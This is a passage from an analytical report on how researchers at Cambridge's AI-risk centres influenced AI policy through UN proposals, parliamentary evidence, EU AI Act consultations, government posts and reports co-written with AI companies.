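The 2019 proposal for a UN regime on AI was one of six submissions chosen from 108 for presentation at a UN town hall meeting, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Haydn Belfield presented it. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation did not adopt the plan. Its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), offered three possible designs for digital cooperation in general instead of a dedicated body for AI.

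The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which resembles one part of the proposal by Kemp and colleagues. But in the same document, they welcomed an international panel that Canada and France were already setting up. Diplomats could have got the idea from that panel, or from the UN's long-established panel on climate change.

Both centres sent written evidence to the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. SJ Beard wrote CSER's with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Belfield. Cave was the main author of CFI's, but staff of both centres helped him, so agreement between the two submissions did not come from independent groups.

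Beard and Cave also appeared before a Lords committee on risk planning in January 2021. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Beard objected that the government's national risk assessment looked only at the immediate future and was classified, so outside experts could not review it properly. Cave argued against treating AI as one separate risk. He said that a committee studying only exploding steam engines 200 years ago would have missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of a new working class. He wanted the government to start from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each more likely.

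The committee members present included Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Lord Browne, who had supplied a testimonial for CSER's case study. Praise from this committee would therefore be weaker evidence of influence than praise from people with no ties to CSER. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to the same committee, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues recommended investing in regulation, auditing and academic research to hold developers accountable. They also wanted Britain to take an early lead on international limits on military AI.

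### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020) supported the plan and suggested additions. A year later, a similar group commented on the draft law in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone et al., 2021). The table compares six of their several dozen recommendations with the AI Act as passed in 2024.

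| Recommendation | Year | In the Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of the compute used for high-risk systems | 2020 | Yes |
| Use several levels of risk, not just "high" and "not high" | 2020 | Yes |
| Have independent centres assess high-risk systems before release | 2020 | Mostly no: many developers assess their own systems |
| Give no exemption to systems already in use | 2020 | No: most are exempt unless their design changes significantly |
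| Consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems | 2021 | Yes, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Let the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight listed areas | 2021 | No |

The requirement to record compute is the best candidate for real influence. Under the White Paper's proposals, developers would keep records of their data and methods, but there was no mention of compute. In June 2020, Belfield and colleagues "strongly" suggested adding it, and the Commission included it in its draft law the following April. The final text, on the European Commission's website, requires a description of the computational resources used to "develop, train, test and validate" a system.

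The recommendation has very similar wording, "build, test and validate", but this is weak evidence of influence because Belfield and colleagues borrowed the phrase from the Commission's own White Paper, which used it about developers' methods. Other groups also answered the consultation, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. An official may also have thought of compute independently. The timing makes influence plausible, but confirming it would take an account from someone who drafted the clause.

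The other two successes have obvious other explanations. Belfield and colleagues credited the idea of several risk levels to Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The group showed foresight on general-purpose systems. In 2020 it wanted the rules to cover suppliers of "multi-purpose AI components", and in 2021 it warned that the draft didn't make clear whether the maker of a model like GPT-3 or the company adapting it would have to comply. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and gave them a much more visible reason to act.

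The rejected recommendations are easier to interpret. The group was able to put its case to the Commission in detail, but it lost on the points that would have restricted companies most. Belfield and colleagues called independent assessment their key recommendation and urged the Commission not to weaken it. They argued that developers often lack expertise in the risks of their own systems, and that self-assessment had failed at Volkswagen and Boeing. The Act still lets developers assess themselves in most of the listed areas, such as recruitment and education. Clarke and colleagues identified the clause to delete so that the Commission could add new areas, but that clause is still in the Act.

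### Researchers who moved into policy

A researcher who joins a government body and helps decide which research gets public money has more direct influence than one who sends evidence to a committee. On 22 May 2024 the British government announced in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* that Avin would join its AI Safety Institute on secondment. He would lead a grant programme with Christopher Summerfield, the institute's research director. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the grants were for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

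After leaving Cambridge, Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where her job included campaigning for its policy recommendations. According to TIME magazine, she spent much of her time advising British officials before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* describes evidence she co-wrote for a House of Commons inquiry. Cambridge helped to train her, but she and her new employer deserve most of the credit for this later work.

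Some researchers move to companies instead. The student newspaper Varsity reported that Google DeepMind has hired a Cambridge academic as a "Philosopher". Such a move can bring ideas into a company, but it also leaves the public with one fewer outside critic.

Avin and Whittlestone worked together again on *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for British policymakers by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* recommended that the government rule out autonomous agents in critical functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and that developers do more "model reporting and information sharing" with regulators.

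That phrase is also the name of a category in the British government's October 2023 list of recommended practices for AI companies. The briefing is dated August 2023, and the short interval and Whittlestone's advisory work make a connection plausible. However, leading American companies had already promised the White House in July that they would share information about AI risks with governments, so British officials could have taken the idea from there. The practices were also voluntary, so even if the briefing influenced the list, it did not create a legal duty.

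Ó hÉigeartaigh's nomination to chair the EU's scientific panel on AI may give him more influence than any of the written submissions did. Belfield has advised three governments, the EU, the UN and leading technology companies, according to his University of Oxford profile. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what they did with his advice.

### Writing reports with AI companies

OpenAI employees helped write the 2018 report on malicious use, the 2020 report on verifiable claims and the 2024 report on computing power. Google DeepMind led the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. In each case, company employees were advising on how companies like their own should behave or how governments should regulate them.

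Working with company staff helps because they know what records a training run produces and which tests are practical, and outsiders may have no other way to find out. A company may also be more willing to follow advice that its own employees helped to write. The CSER case study gives the example of the 2018 report, which suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication. In early 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results.

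The university called this a "CSER recommendation", but Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI were among the report's authors, so OpenAI may have been following an idea that its own staff brought to the report. The supporting testimonial came from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI companies, not from OpenAI.

Readers also need to know who wrote the advice. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, Avin and Belfield said they had written the 2018 report with experts "from academia and industry". They did not name the companies, so an official who read only the submission would not have learned that OpenAI was involved.

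A more serious objection is that company authors can affect which questions a report covers. The 2020 report discusses how a developer can support its claims, but not whether the developer should be building its systems at all. A company also gains a reputation for responsibility by writing with Cambridge academics, even if it does not adopt the recommendations.

Belfield's work in 2020 allows a rough comparison of advice written with and without a company. The report he co-led with OpenAI staff recommended a task force to study audits. The response to the White Paper he wrote with other academics that year called for compulsory outside assessment before release and said that companies should not be "marking their own homework". The difference is partly because the Commission had asked about a proposed law. The response also relied on the joint report for its advice on compute records, audit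 trails and red teams, so working with OpenAI gave the academics practical details for a stricter proposal.

The 2024 report discusses chips that stop working without a regulator's licence, so company authors do not always keep strong measures out of a report. But the report does not show which measures the OpenAI staff opposed. Publishing each author's disagreements by name would let readers judge the companies' influence.

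The programme has also criticised its former partners. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 report, led the 2023 assessment that gave OpenAI's safety policy a C and Meta's an F. His 2026 preprint on lobbying examines how OpenAI and others used fear of China to seek money and looser rules. Janjeva and colleagues warned that the loudest voices, often in industry, could shape policy to suit their own interests. Whittlestone told TIME that she was "somewhat skeptical" of companies' promises that large benefits would come soon.

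This is good evidence that working with companies did not silence the researchers, though it cannot show what they left out of the joint reports. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, received the highest grade in the 2023 assessment, but anyone who suspected favouritism could check the public scoring sheet.

### Published criticism and replies

Critics have charged that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and have also questioned the programme's work on the AI race and on audits. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* objected that the race was already real, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later conceded that this was true of American companies.

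Raji and colleagues objected to letting developers choose which claims auditors check, and their objection applies directly to the 2020 report. Brundage and his co-authors, three of them at Cambridge, largely accepted this objection in their 2026 successor to that report. Their advice had moved closer to what Belfield and colleagues asked of the Commission in 2020.
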